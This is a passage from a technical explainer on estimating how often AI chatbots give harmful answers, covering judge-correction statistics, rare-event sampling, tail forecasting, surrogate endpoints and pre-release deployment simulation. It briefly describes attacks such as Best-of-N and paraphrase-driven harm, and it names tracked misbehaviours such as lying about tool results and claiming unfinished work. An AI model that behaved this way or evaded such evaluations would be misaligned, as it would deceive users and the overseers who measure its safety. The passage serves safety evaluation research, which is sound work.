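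The test uses the human labels only to learn about the judge. It ignores the fact that people found 5% of the answers harmful, which is itself evidence about the chatbot. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses that evidence. As Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set it out, PPI takes the judge's flagged rate on the large set and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the small one:

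θ̂ = q̂ + (1/n) Σ (human label − judge label)

Each label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The second term estimates the specification error without separating it into a TPR and an FPR. In the example, people labelled 50 answers harmful and the judge flagged 64, so the correction is −1.4 points. If the judge flags 5.4% of the large set, the corrected estimate is 4.0%.

A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much weight to give the judge:

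θ̂ = h + λ(q̂ − q̂ₕ)

Among the answers that people labelled, h is the share they labelled harmful and q̂ₕ is the share the judge flagged. A weight λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 uses the human labels alone. In the example, the estimate's variance is smallest when λ is about 0.63.

The table compares the methods at a tolerance of 5%, with standard errors calculated for a true rate of 5%. The last column shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

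| Method | Estimated failure rate must be below | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.9% | 1,000 |
| Feng and colleagues' test | 4.0% | 1,260 |
| PPI | 4.1% | 1,590 |
| PPI++ | 4.2% | 2,260 |
| Feng and colleagues' test, with TPR and FPR known exactly | 4.5% | 6,140 |

The methods can give different results on the same data. When the judge flags 5.4% of the large set, the inversion formula gives 3.9% and the model passes Feng and colleagues' test. PPI++ gives 4.4%, because it also uses the 50 harmful answers in the human-labelled set, and the model fails.

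Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the inversion formula in large samples, and that no method is more precise than PPI++ with the best weight for yes-or-no labels without further assumptions. But PPI requires the human-labelled answers to have the same failure rate as the rest. Suppose the company reuses the correction of −1.4 points for a worse chatbot that gives harmful answers 10% of the time. The judge flags 10.8%, so PPI gives 9.4%. The inversion formula still gives 10% if the judge's TPR and FPR have not changed. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

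*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work of this kind assumes a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing which answers to label. A team that labels more answers wherever early results look worrying needs a method designed for adaptive sampling.

### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

The last row of the table shows how much the test loses when the company doesn't know the judge's error rates. If the company knows both rates, the judge's labels are worth 6,140 human labels. If it has to estimate the rates from its 1,000 human labels, the test gains only the equivalent of 260 more. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of this loss by ruling out implausible error rates.

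Their method looks for the values of θ, TPR and FPR that make the observed counts most probable. It maximises

n₁₁ log(θ TPR) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − TPR)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ) FPR) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)(1 − FPR)) + N₁ log q + N₀ log(1 − q)

The first four counts divide the human-labelled answers by human label, then by judge label, so n₁₀ is the number of harmful answers the judge missed. N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of flagged and unflagged answers in the large set, and q is the flagged rate implied by the three unknowns. Without further limits, this estimate is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. Shen and colleagues also require TPR and FPR to stay within set intervals.

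These intervals could come from outside knowledge, such as earlier tests of the same judge. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues instead calculate them from the human labels as 75% credible intervals. Each interval has a 75% probability of containing the true rate, assuming all values were equally likely beforehand. In the example, the intervals are about 83–93% for the TPR and 1.6–2.6% for the FPR. Each has a 25% chance of missing the true rate, so there is a 44% chance that at least one does.

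Limits in the wrong place bias the estimate. Shen and colleagues derive the size of this bias for the simpler case where the user fixes both rates. If the company fixed the FPR at 3% when it was really 2%, then by their formula a model with a true failure rate of 5% would be estimated at about 4.1%, or 0.9 points too low. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not remove this error. A one-point mistake in the TPR would change the estimate by only 0.05 points.

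On real data, the method reduced mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly what 10% more labels of both kinds would achieve. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover using the same labels both to set the intervals and to estimate the failure rate. The method is therefore better suited to tracking a failure rate than to certifying that it is below a limit.

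### What the experiments found

Feng and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data, on small language models that classified toxic comments and hate speech, and on answers from the Alpaca-7B chatbot that people had labelled safe or unsafe. They redrew the data 1,000 times for each setting. All the methods kept false certifications at about 5%. Their test rejected fewer safe models than a test using only human labels, but only when the judge was accurate enough. The PPI methods usually did better than their test, especially with poor judges, but no method matched the version of the test with known error rates. In synthetic data with a TPR of 95% and 100 human labels, the judge stopped helping once its FPR reached 50%.

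Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out how accurate a judge has to be before the inversion formula is more precise than using the same labels for a direct count. For a judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers, their condition requires an accuracy of about 96% when the failure rate is 5%, and about 99% when it is 1%, even with unlimited judge labels. None of the seven judges they measured on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

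### Too few harmful examples

If the tolerance were 0.5% instead of 5%, a random sample of 1,000 answers from a model at the limit would contain about five harmful ones. With the same judge, Feng and colleagues' threshold would be 1.7% of answers flagged. The judge flags 2% of harmless answers, so a model that never gave a harmful answer would usually fail. People reading the same 1,000 answers could certify the model directly if they found at most one harmful answer.

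Five examples are also too few to estimate the TPR precisely. If the judge catches all five, the estimated TPR is 100% and the formula for c assigns it no uncertainty, although a true TPR as low as 55% would be consistent with that result at 95% confidence. Overestimating the TPR raises the threshold and makes it easier for an unsafe model to pass. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' confidence interval adds one success and one failure to each count, which turns five out of five into six out of seven, or 86%. Feng and colleagues suggest exact binomial intervals for such cases.

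Feng and colleagues also describe a classifier that was wrongly certified using only 25 human-labelled tweets. Its true error rate was 41%, above the tolerance of 30%. In the 25 tweets, the judge caught all eight errors but also flagged nine of the 17 correct classifications, for an estimated FPR of 53%. This estimate raised the threshold so far that a flagged rate of 45% passed. The inversion formula would have exposed the problem, because it gives an impossible error rate of −17% for these figures. A company should check that the inverted estimate is possible before it accepts a certificate.

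One remedy is to collect harmful answers on purpose, since the inversion formula works even if the human-labelled set has an unrealistic share of them. But the extra examples must be as hard to recognise as the chatbot's real harmful answers. If people write blatant examples, the estimated TPR will be too high. The company also needs ways to find very rare failures, which the next section covers.

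### A judge that errs differently on a new model

The error rates a company measures for a judge on one model may not hold for its next model. Suppose the new model's harmful answers are subtler, so the judge's TPR on them is 60% instead of 90%. At a true failure rate of 6%, the judge would flag about 5.5% of answers. That is right at the threshold in the worked example, so if the company reused the old error rates, the unsafe model would pass about half the time.

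Differences of this size occur in practice. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise a safety judge's miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of judge error rates for two models can reverse their ranking. The study compared how accurately two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions. For one judge, TPR − FPR was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, yet the inversion formula with shared rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true difference.

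Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model and the difference between the models, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a reason not to use the same error rates for both models, but a small one does not make doing so safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared rates still put Gemma 9 points behind.

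### Disagreement among labellers

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that labellers agree or settle their differences by a fixed rule, and Feng and colleagues leave disagreement to future work.

The rule for combining several people's labels can change the measured failure rate. Suppose three people label each of 1,000 answers. All three call 30 answers harmful, only two call another 20 harmful, only one calls another 20 harmful, and nobody calls the remaining 930 harmful. The failure rate is 3% if a harmful label requires all three votes, 5% if it requires a majority, and 7% if one vote is enough. The labellers are unanimous on 96% of all answers, but they disagree on 40 of the 70 that at least one of them called harmful. A company should therefore report agreement on those 70 answers separately and choose the rule before it sees the results.

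Labelling mistakes also distort the judge's measured error rates. If 5% of answers are harmful and labellers wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, a set of 1,000 contains about 50 answers correctly labelled harmful and 9.5 wrongly labelled harmful. A perfect judge would appear to have a TPR of 84%. Using these labels to correct the judge's results would give a failure rate of about 6% instead of 5%, because the correction reproduces the labellers' mistakes.

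The labellers' instructions also affect what the corrected rate means. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) asked people to label whether a model complied with a harmful request, regardless of whether its answer would have worked. A failure rate based on such labels measures how often the model complies with harmful requests, not the probability that someone gets hurt.

### Answers selected by the judge

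A judge's error rates also change when someone uses the judge to select the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* studied attacks that try to make chatbots give harmful answers. One of them, Best-of-N, samples many answers to variations of a request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. If the judge has an FPR of 2% and its errors are independent, it has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers, so the attack can appear to succeed without producing anything harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful.

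The paper's four judges performed close to chance on a balanced set of human-labelled answers. However, people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. The results therefore don't show the four judges' error rates on ordinary conversations or how many harmful answers the flagging judge missed. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

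Selection can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. As the previous section explains, training against a judge favours harmful answers that the judge misses. Filtering has the same effect. Suppose the company blocks every answer that its judge flags. If the judge labels a given answer the same way every time, it will flag none of the answers that users see, so its TPR on them is zero. With the old TPR and FPR, the inversion formula gives an impossible failure rate of −2.3%. In the worked example, 50 of every 9,360 answers that reach users are harmful, or about 0.5%. To estimate that rate, the company needs people to label answers that have passed the filter.

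## Estimating failures too rare to see in a test

Suppose people read 1,000 answers that have passed the company's filter and find none harmful. The measured failure rate is zero, but a low failure rate would often give the same result. If the true rate is p and the answers are independent, the chance that all n of them are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

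(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 1,000 clean trials the limit is 0.3%, so a chatbot that answers a million requests a day could still give 3,000 harmful answers. Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule when a side effect never appears in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

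The number of trials needed to rule out a failure rate is inversely proportional to that rate. If each of n independent trials has a small probability p of failure, the chance of seeing no failures is about e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures. A test with no failures is good evidence against a given rate only if that rate would lead us to expect about three or more, because the chance of seeing none would then be about 5% or less. Ruling out a rate one-tenth as high takes ten times as many trials.

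| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares eight safety test suites, including AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. The largest has 2,100. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 has an 81% chance of giving no harmful answers on the largest suite.

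The limit is higher than 3/n if the test misses failures. If reviewers notice only half of the harmful answers, it doubles to 6/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a trial, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Similar prompts also raise the limit. If a test has 1,000 prompts in families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction counts them as about 526 independent prompts, which raises the limit from 0.3% to roughly 0.57%.

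Published results often omit the information needed to apply the rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a 0% failure rate reported without the number of trials or the rounding convention need not mean zero failures. Four failures in 1,000 trials round to 0%, but the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 0.9%, three times the limit for 1,000 trials with no failures.

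*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding the limits for separate harms is too pessimistic. If a company runs 1,000 trials for each of ten harms and sees no failures, the 95% limit for each harm is 0.3%, and the ten limits add up to 3%. But if the ten rates added up to more than 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures in all ten tests would be below 5%, so the 95% limit on their sum is still 0.3%.

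### Rare questions and rare answers

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question safely a thousand times and harmfully the next. Its overall failure rate depends on this randomness and on which questions people ask. Let Q(c) be the probability of a harmful answer to query c. The failure rate is the average of Q(c) over the reference distribution, the population of queries that the claim covers:

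P(harm) = E[Q(c)]

Sampling one answer to each of 1,000 randomly chosen queries captures variation in both the queries and the model's answers. Sampling 1,000 answers to a single query gives an upper limit on the failure rate for that query only. Deliberately searching for prompts that cause harm does not give a failure rate, because finding a failure is different from estimating its probability, as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes.

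In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single answer per query can miss. They took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, added no tricks to get around the models' safeguards, and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five models. The table compares these samples with a single answer per request, generated by always choosing the most probable next word.

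| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is very sensitive to judge errors, because each extra answer is another chance for a false flag. An estimate of Q(c) is more informative, but sampling 10,000 answers to every query takes a lot of compute.

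### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by sampling from a *proposal* model, a version of the target model that gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer to correct for the change:

Q(c) = E_q[ (p(x | c) / q(x | c)) × h(x) ]

Here x is an answer sampled from the proposal, p(x | c) and q(x | c) are its probabilities under the target and the proposal, and h(x) is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. The formula is exact because each answer is sampled with probability q(x | c), which cancels the denominator and leaves p(x | c). The estimate is the average of the weighted values of h(x) over k sampled answers.

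Suppose the target gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the proposal does so half the time, with every harmful answer 5,000 times as likely as under the target. Out of 1,000 samples from the proposal, about 500 are harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000, so the estimate is 500/(5,000 × 1,000), or one in 10,000. Its typical error is about 3% of the true value. A sample of 1,000 answers from the target itself would have a 90% chance of containing no harmful answers. Real weights vary from answer to answer, so the reduction in the number of samples needed is smaller.

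The method requires the exact probability of each answer under both models. Angell and colleagues' version also needs access to the target's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have. The proposal model must also be able to produce every harmful answer that the target can.

Even when the proposal meets this last condition, it can produce some harmful answers too rarely. In the example, suppose half of the target's harmful answers are of a kind that the proposal produces once in a million samples. In 999 runs out of 1,000, the 1,000 samples include none of them. The estimate is then about half the true value, and a safety team can't detect the error from the data. In the remaining run, one such answer has a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to about 500 times the true value. The estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over all runs is correct, but the team normally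 sees only one run.

Angell and colleagues' estimates for the StrongREJECT requests, from 1,000 proposal samples, generally agreed with direct estimates from 10,000 target samples. Across their tests, the researchers report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they say 500 are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. However, they excluded requests for which direct sampling found no harm, which would be most of the requests for Phi-4 and Olmo-3-7B. The comparison therefore can't confirm much smaller estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. For a request with no harmful answer in 10,000, direct sampling shows only that Q(c) is below about 0.03%.

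The savings were less clear when *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compared importance sampling with its own method. With 1,024 samples on Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling gave average estimates that were off by 31%, 44% and 129% in three categories of harm. The paper also tested it on a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. Direct sampling with the same number of samples would have given about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵, so importance sampling saved no samples there.

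Liu and colleagues' method instead samples only from the original model. It pauses partway through writing a batch of answers and groups similar beginnings. It then continues about the same number from each group, copying beginnings in small groups and dropping some in large ones. It weights the continuations so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that turn out harmful, and it is unbiased however the method groups the beginnings.

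Precision still depends on good grouping. On the story task, one version needed about half as many samples as direct sampling, but a version that grouped beginnings only by their current toxicity score needed more than twice as many. The main version's errors on Llama-3.1-8B were between 14% and 26%. The error percentages for the story task mean little because the reference figure came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million.

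Liu and colleagues also found that importance sampling can be inaccurate when the definition of harm changes after sampling. They lowered the toxicity threshold, so that more stories counted as toxic, and reused the old samples. For the broadest definition, the importance-sampling estimate was 58% too low, because the proposal concentrated on stories that were toxic under the old definition. Their own method was off by at most 14%. A company that widens its definition of harm should therefore choose a new proposal and sample again.

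### The same question in other words

Each of these estimates covers only the random variation in one model's answers to one exact query, under one set of sampling settings. To test the effect of wording, Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each. The rewrites were ordinary paraphrases, not attempts to defeat the safeguards, but they often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

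Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but the estimate was 19% for the most harmful of the 25 rewrites. Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such differences, but a rate of 19% is easy to confirm by direct sampling. When Angell and colleagues directly sampled answers to the rewrites with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared sooner.

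The overall risk can depend almost entirely on a few wordings. If users chose among those 25 rewrites at random and the other 24 never led to harm, the failure rate would be 0.19/25, or about 0.8%, which is roughly 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. More samples of the original wording would make its estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 0.8%.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

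In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the variation between queries to make forecasts. They estimate Q(c) for each query in a small test, then predict the highest value it will reach among the many more queries that users will send.

Their method comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of n independent values, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three distributions as n grows. Jones and colleagues assume that one of the three, the Gumbel distribution, applies to the score

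ψ = −log(−log Q(c))

which rises as Q(c) rises. In the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, the share of queries with a score above ψ falls exponentially, so its logarithm is a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. If one query in n has a score above ψₙ, the left-hand side is −log n, and

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a

Each tenfold increase in n raises the score by the same amount. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

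Because of the double logarithm, equal steps in the score multiply the exponent of Q(c) by a constant. Suppose one test query in 100 has a Q(c) above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a Q(c) above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Shrinking it by another third gives a forecast of 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for one query in 10,000, and the next step gives 1.7% for one in 100,000. Small errors in the test can change the forecast substantially. If the second measurement had been 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for one in 100,000 would have been 0.3%.

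The forecasts can cover randomness in both queries and answers. If a model answers each of n queries once, the chance of at least one harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues call the aggregate risk, is

1 − (1 − Q(c₁)) × (1 − Q(c₂)) × … × (1 − Q(cₙ))

The chance of at least one harmful answer across many queries can be high even if no single query is likely to produce one. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million risk, the chance is 63%.

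In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a language model write up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest Q(c) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword. The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The baseline assumes that all the scores, not just the tail, follow a normal distribution.

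| What they forecast | Gumbel method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest Q(c) among the later queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with Q(c) above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel forecast of the highest Q(c) was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low, and so understated the risk, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. In forecasts for 10,000 queries, increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error from 2.2 orders of magnitude to 1.3.

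In a smaller experiment that came closer to measuring actual harm, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of dangerous information. The average error for the highest Q(c) was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The result covers only 10,000 queries in total, and only substances for which no query in a 100-query sample had a Q(c) above 50%.

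In their forecasts, Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who change their methods after release would break this assumption. Even if the distribution never changes, the line can miss a separate group of dangerous queries. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 2% chance of including the trick, so it would normally not affect the ten highest scores. The chance that it appears at least once among 90,000 later queries is 83%.

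The reasons for choosing the Gumbel distribution are an analogy with how language models improve during training and the distribution's fit to data. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only up to about three orders of magnitude beyond the test size, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude.

Angell and colleagues combine importance sampling with this kind of forecast. They estimated Q(c) for all 7,725 rewrites, randomly assigned 30% to a test set, and used that set to predict the highest values in the remaining 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because each request had 25 rewrites, so nearly every request in the larger set also had rewrites in the test set. Keeping all rewrites of a request in the same set would make the test harder.

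### Reaching a rare event in stages

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of more common ones. Their method, RareTrap, uses subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published in 2001. If an answer has to pass two lower thresholds, F₁ and F₂, on the way to the target F₃, then

P(F₃) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₂)

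Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. In one experiment, Eshra and colleagues set out to estimate the probability that the model Qwen3-14B would produce an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. The method automatically sets each intermediate threshold at the length that the longest 10% of answers reach.

| Stage | Prompts | Length to reach | Share that reach it |
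|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 random prompts | 440 tokens | 10% |
| 2 | 1,000 prompts whose answers have at least 440 tokens | 645 tokens | 10% |
| 3 | 1,000 prompts whose answers have at least 645 tokens | 20,000 tokens | 33.1% |

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331, or 0.33%. For stage 2, RareTrap keeps the 100 prompts with the longest answers and makes small random changes to them. If the answer to a changed prompt still has at least 440 tokens, the new prompt replaces the old one; otherwise, the old one counts again. The rule for proposing changes keeps the sample faithful to the original distribution, restricted to prompts that pass the threshold. Stages 2 and 3 need 900 new prompts each, so the whole estimate takes 2,800 prompts.

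Direct sampling with 2,800 prompts would find about nine such answers, for a typical error of 33%. RareTrap's error would be about 14% if the prompts within each stage were independent. In practice it is larger, because the prompts in each later stage descend from only 100 earlier ones. RareTrap's advantage grows for rarer events, since an event ten times rarer adds only one stage. If the prompts were again independent, estimating the rate of a one-in-a-million event would take six stages and 5,500 prompts for an error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 19 million prompts for the same error.

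Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four settings, with five runs each. In all four, RareTrap's average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The researchers make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

The method depends on a score that rises gradually on the way to the failure. Answer length is one such score, and it can be measured without a judge. If an answer either contains working dangerous instructions or does not, there may be no intermediate threshold to guide the search. A judge that grades answers on a scale could supply a score, but its errors would affect every stage. The search can also miss failures unlike anything in the earlier stages, such as a prompt that makes the model run on forever although all similar prompts get short answers.

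The open models always chose the most probable next word, so their results varied only with the prompt. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used their normal random sampling, so their answers to the same prompt could also vary. The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the two models used different reasoning settings.

These figures apply to very artificial prompts. RareTrap draws random numbers and turns them into 40 tokens from a helper model's vocabulary, so the prompts do not resemble ordinary requests. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing the helper model can also change the result greatly. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens was 54.5% with itself as the helper and 0.9% with a small Qwen model.

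Eshra and colleagues say readers should treat the probabilities as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". With the helper model fixed, the probabilities can be used to compare how likely several models are to run on when given the same strange prompts. To estimate the risk for its own users, a company would have to start with a generator of realistic requests and check the estimate against failures observed in use.

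## Checking a surrogate against outcomes

Engineers can check a forecast of a failure rate only against failures that occur in use. Few such checks exist for AI systems. Medicine and road safety have decades of outcome records, which help show what a check requires and how a plausible surrogate can fail it.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

A drug trial that waits for deaths can take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this a *surrogate endpoint*. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for deciding when a surrogate endpoint can stand in for the true outcome of a trial:

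1. The treatment changes the surrogate.
2. The treatment changes the true outcome.
3. The surrogate is associated with the true outcome.
4. For patients with the same surrogate value, the outcome does not depend on the treatment: P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet, because it requires the treatment's whole effect on the outcome to pass through the surrogate. A correlation between surrogate and outcome across patients cannot establish this. Suppose half of all heart patients have frequent extra heartbeats, and 10% of these patients die within a year, compared with 4% of the others. Overall mortality is 7%. A drug reduces the share with frequent extra beats from 50% to 10%, so if it affected deaths only through the beats, mortality would fall to 4.6%. But suppose the drug also adds five percentage points to everyone's risk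 by another route. Mortality then rises to 9.6%. Patients with frequent extra beats are six percentage points more likely to die than the others with or without the drug, so the correlation does not reveal the harm.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, is a similar case. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains the reasoning for the treatment. Heart attacks often leave patients with extra heartbeats, which can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Suppressing the extra beats should therefore have saved lives.

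In a preliminary phase, CAST identified patients whose extra heartbeats a drug suppressed. It then compared drugs with placebo only in those patients, so all of them had already succeeded on the surrogate. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 patients received encainide or flecainide and 743 received a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial after an average of 10 months per patient, because the drugs had multiplied the risk of death by 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and the risk of death from arrhythmia by 3.6. The full results, published in 1991, listed 63 deaths in the drug group (8.3%) and 26 in the placebo group (3.5%). *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of excess deaths and cardiac arrests.

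*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied CAST's result too widely, to patients with kinds of heart disease that the trial did not cover. Evidence that a surrogate fails, like evidence that it works, is specific to the treatment and patients studied.

Statisticians therefore prefer to validate a surrogate across many trials. Each trial provides one data point, which pairs the treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the outcome. Suppose a line fitted to these points predicts that deaths fall by half as much as the surrogate does, with a margin of 10 percentage points either way for a new trial. A new drug would then have to reduce the surrogate by more than 20%, the *surrogate threshold effect*, before we could confidently predict fewer deaths. Anyone using this threshold still has to assume that the new drug works like the drugs in the earlier trials.

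### Near misses on the road

A single junction may have only a few crashes a year, so road-safety engineers also count near misses. One common measure is *time to collision*, the distance between two vehicles divided by their closing speed. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. At junctions, engineers often use *post-encroachment time*, the interval between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it, which is zero in a crash.

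Since crashes and near misses lie on the same scale, an extreme-value model can extend the distribution of near misses to zero. Let y be the amount by which an interval falls short of 1.5 seconds. The usual model for such a tail is the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the spread and ξ the shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). Suppose a camera records 100 near misses (intervals below 1.5 seconds) each week, and σ is 0.2 seconds. With ξ = 0, about one near miss in 1,800 reaches an interval of zero, which is a crash, so the model predicts about 2.9 crashes a year. With ξ = −0.1, it predicts one crash in about 200 years. The standard error of ξ from 100 near misses is about 0.1, so a week of video is too little to distinguish the two values of ξ.

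Praprut Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko tested this approach in 2006 on right-angle crashes at junctions with traffic lights. Their estimates showed a promising relationship with historical crash counts, but a few hours of video per junction gave imprecise results. They calculated that three to six weeks of observation would be as precise as four years of crash records.

For automated driving, Daniel Åsljung, Jonas Nilsson and Jonas Fredriksson (2017) found that the choice of near-miss measure strongly affected the conclusions from extreme-value models. Crash records from human drivers may not show which measure is right for software, because changing the driver can break Prentice's fourth criterion. With the same time to collision, a computer that brakes within a tenth of a second may be safer than a person. But software that fails to detect a pedestrian can cause a crash without earlier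 near misses.

### Simulating a deployment before release

Developers of language models can compare forecasts with outcomes when they release a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI for models in the GPT-5 series. Their method has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
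2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Fix a judge prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers that the judge flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judges to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe assistance with self-harm. The other nine included lying about what a tool returned, claiming to have finished work the model had not done, and "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. The data covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4.

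The test on GPT-5.4 was the most rigorous because Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, whereas the tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. They registered a first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team inspected the results.

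### How the forecasts compared with production

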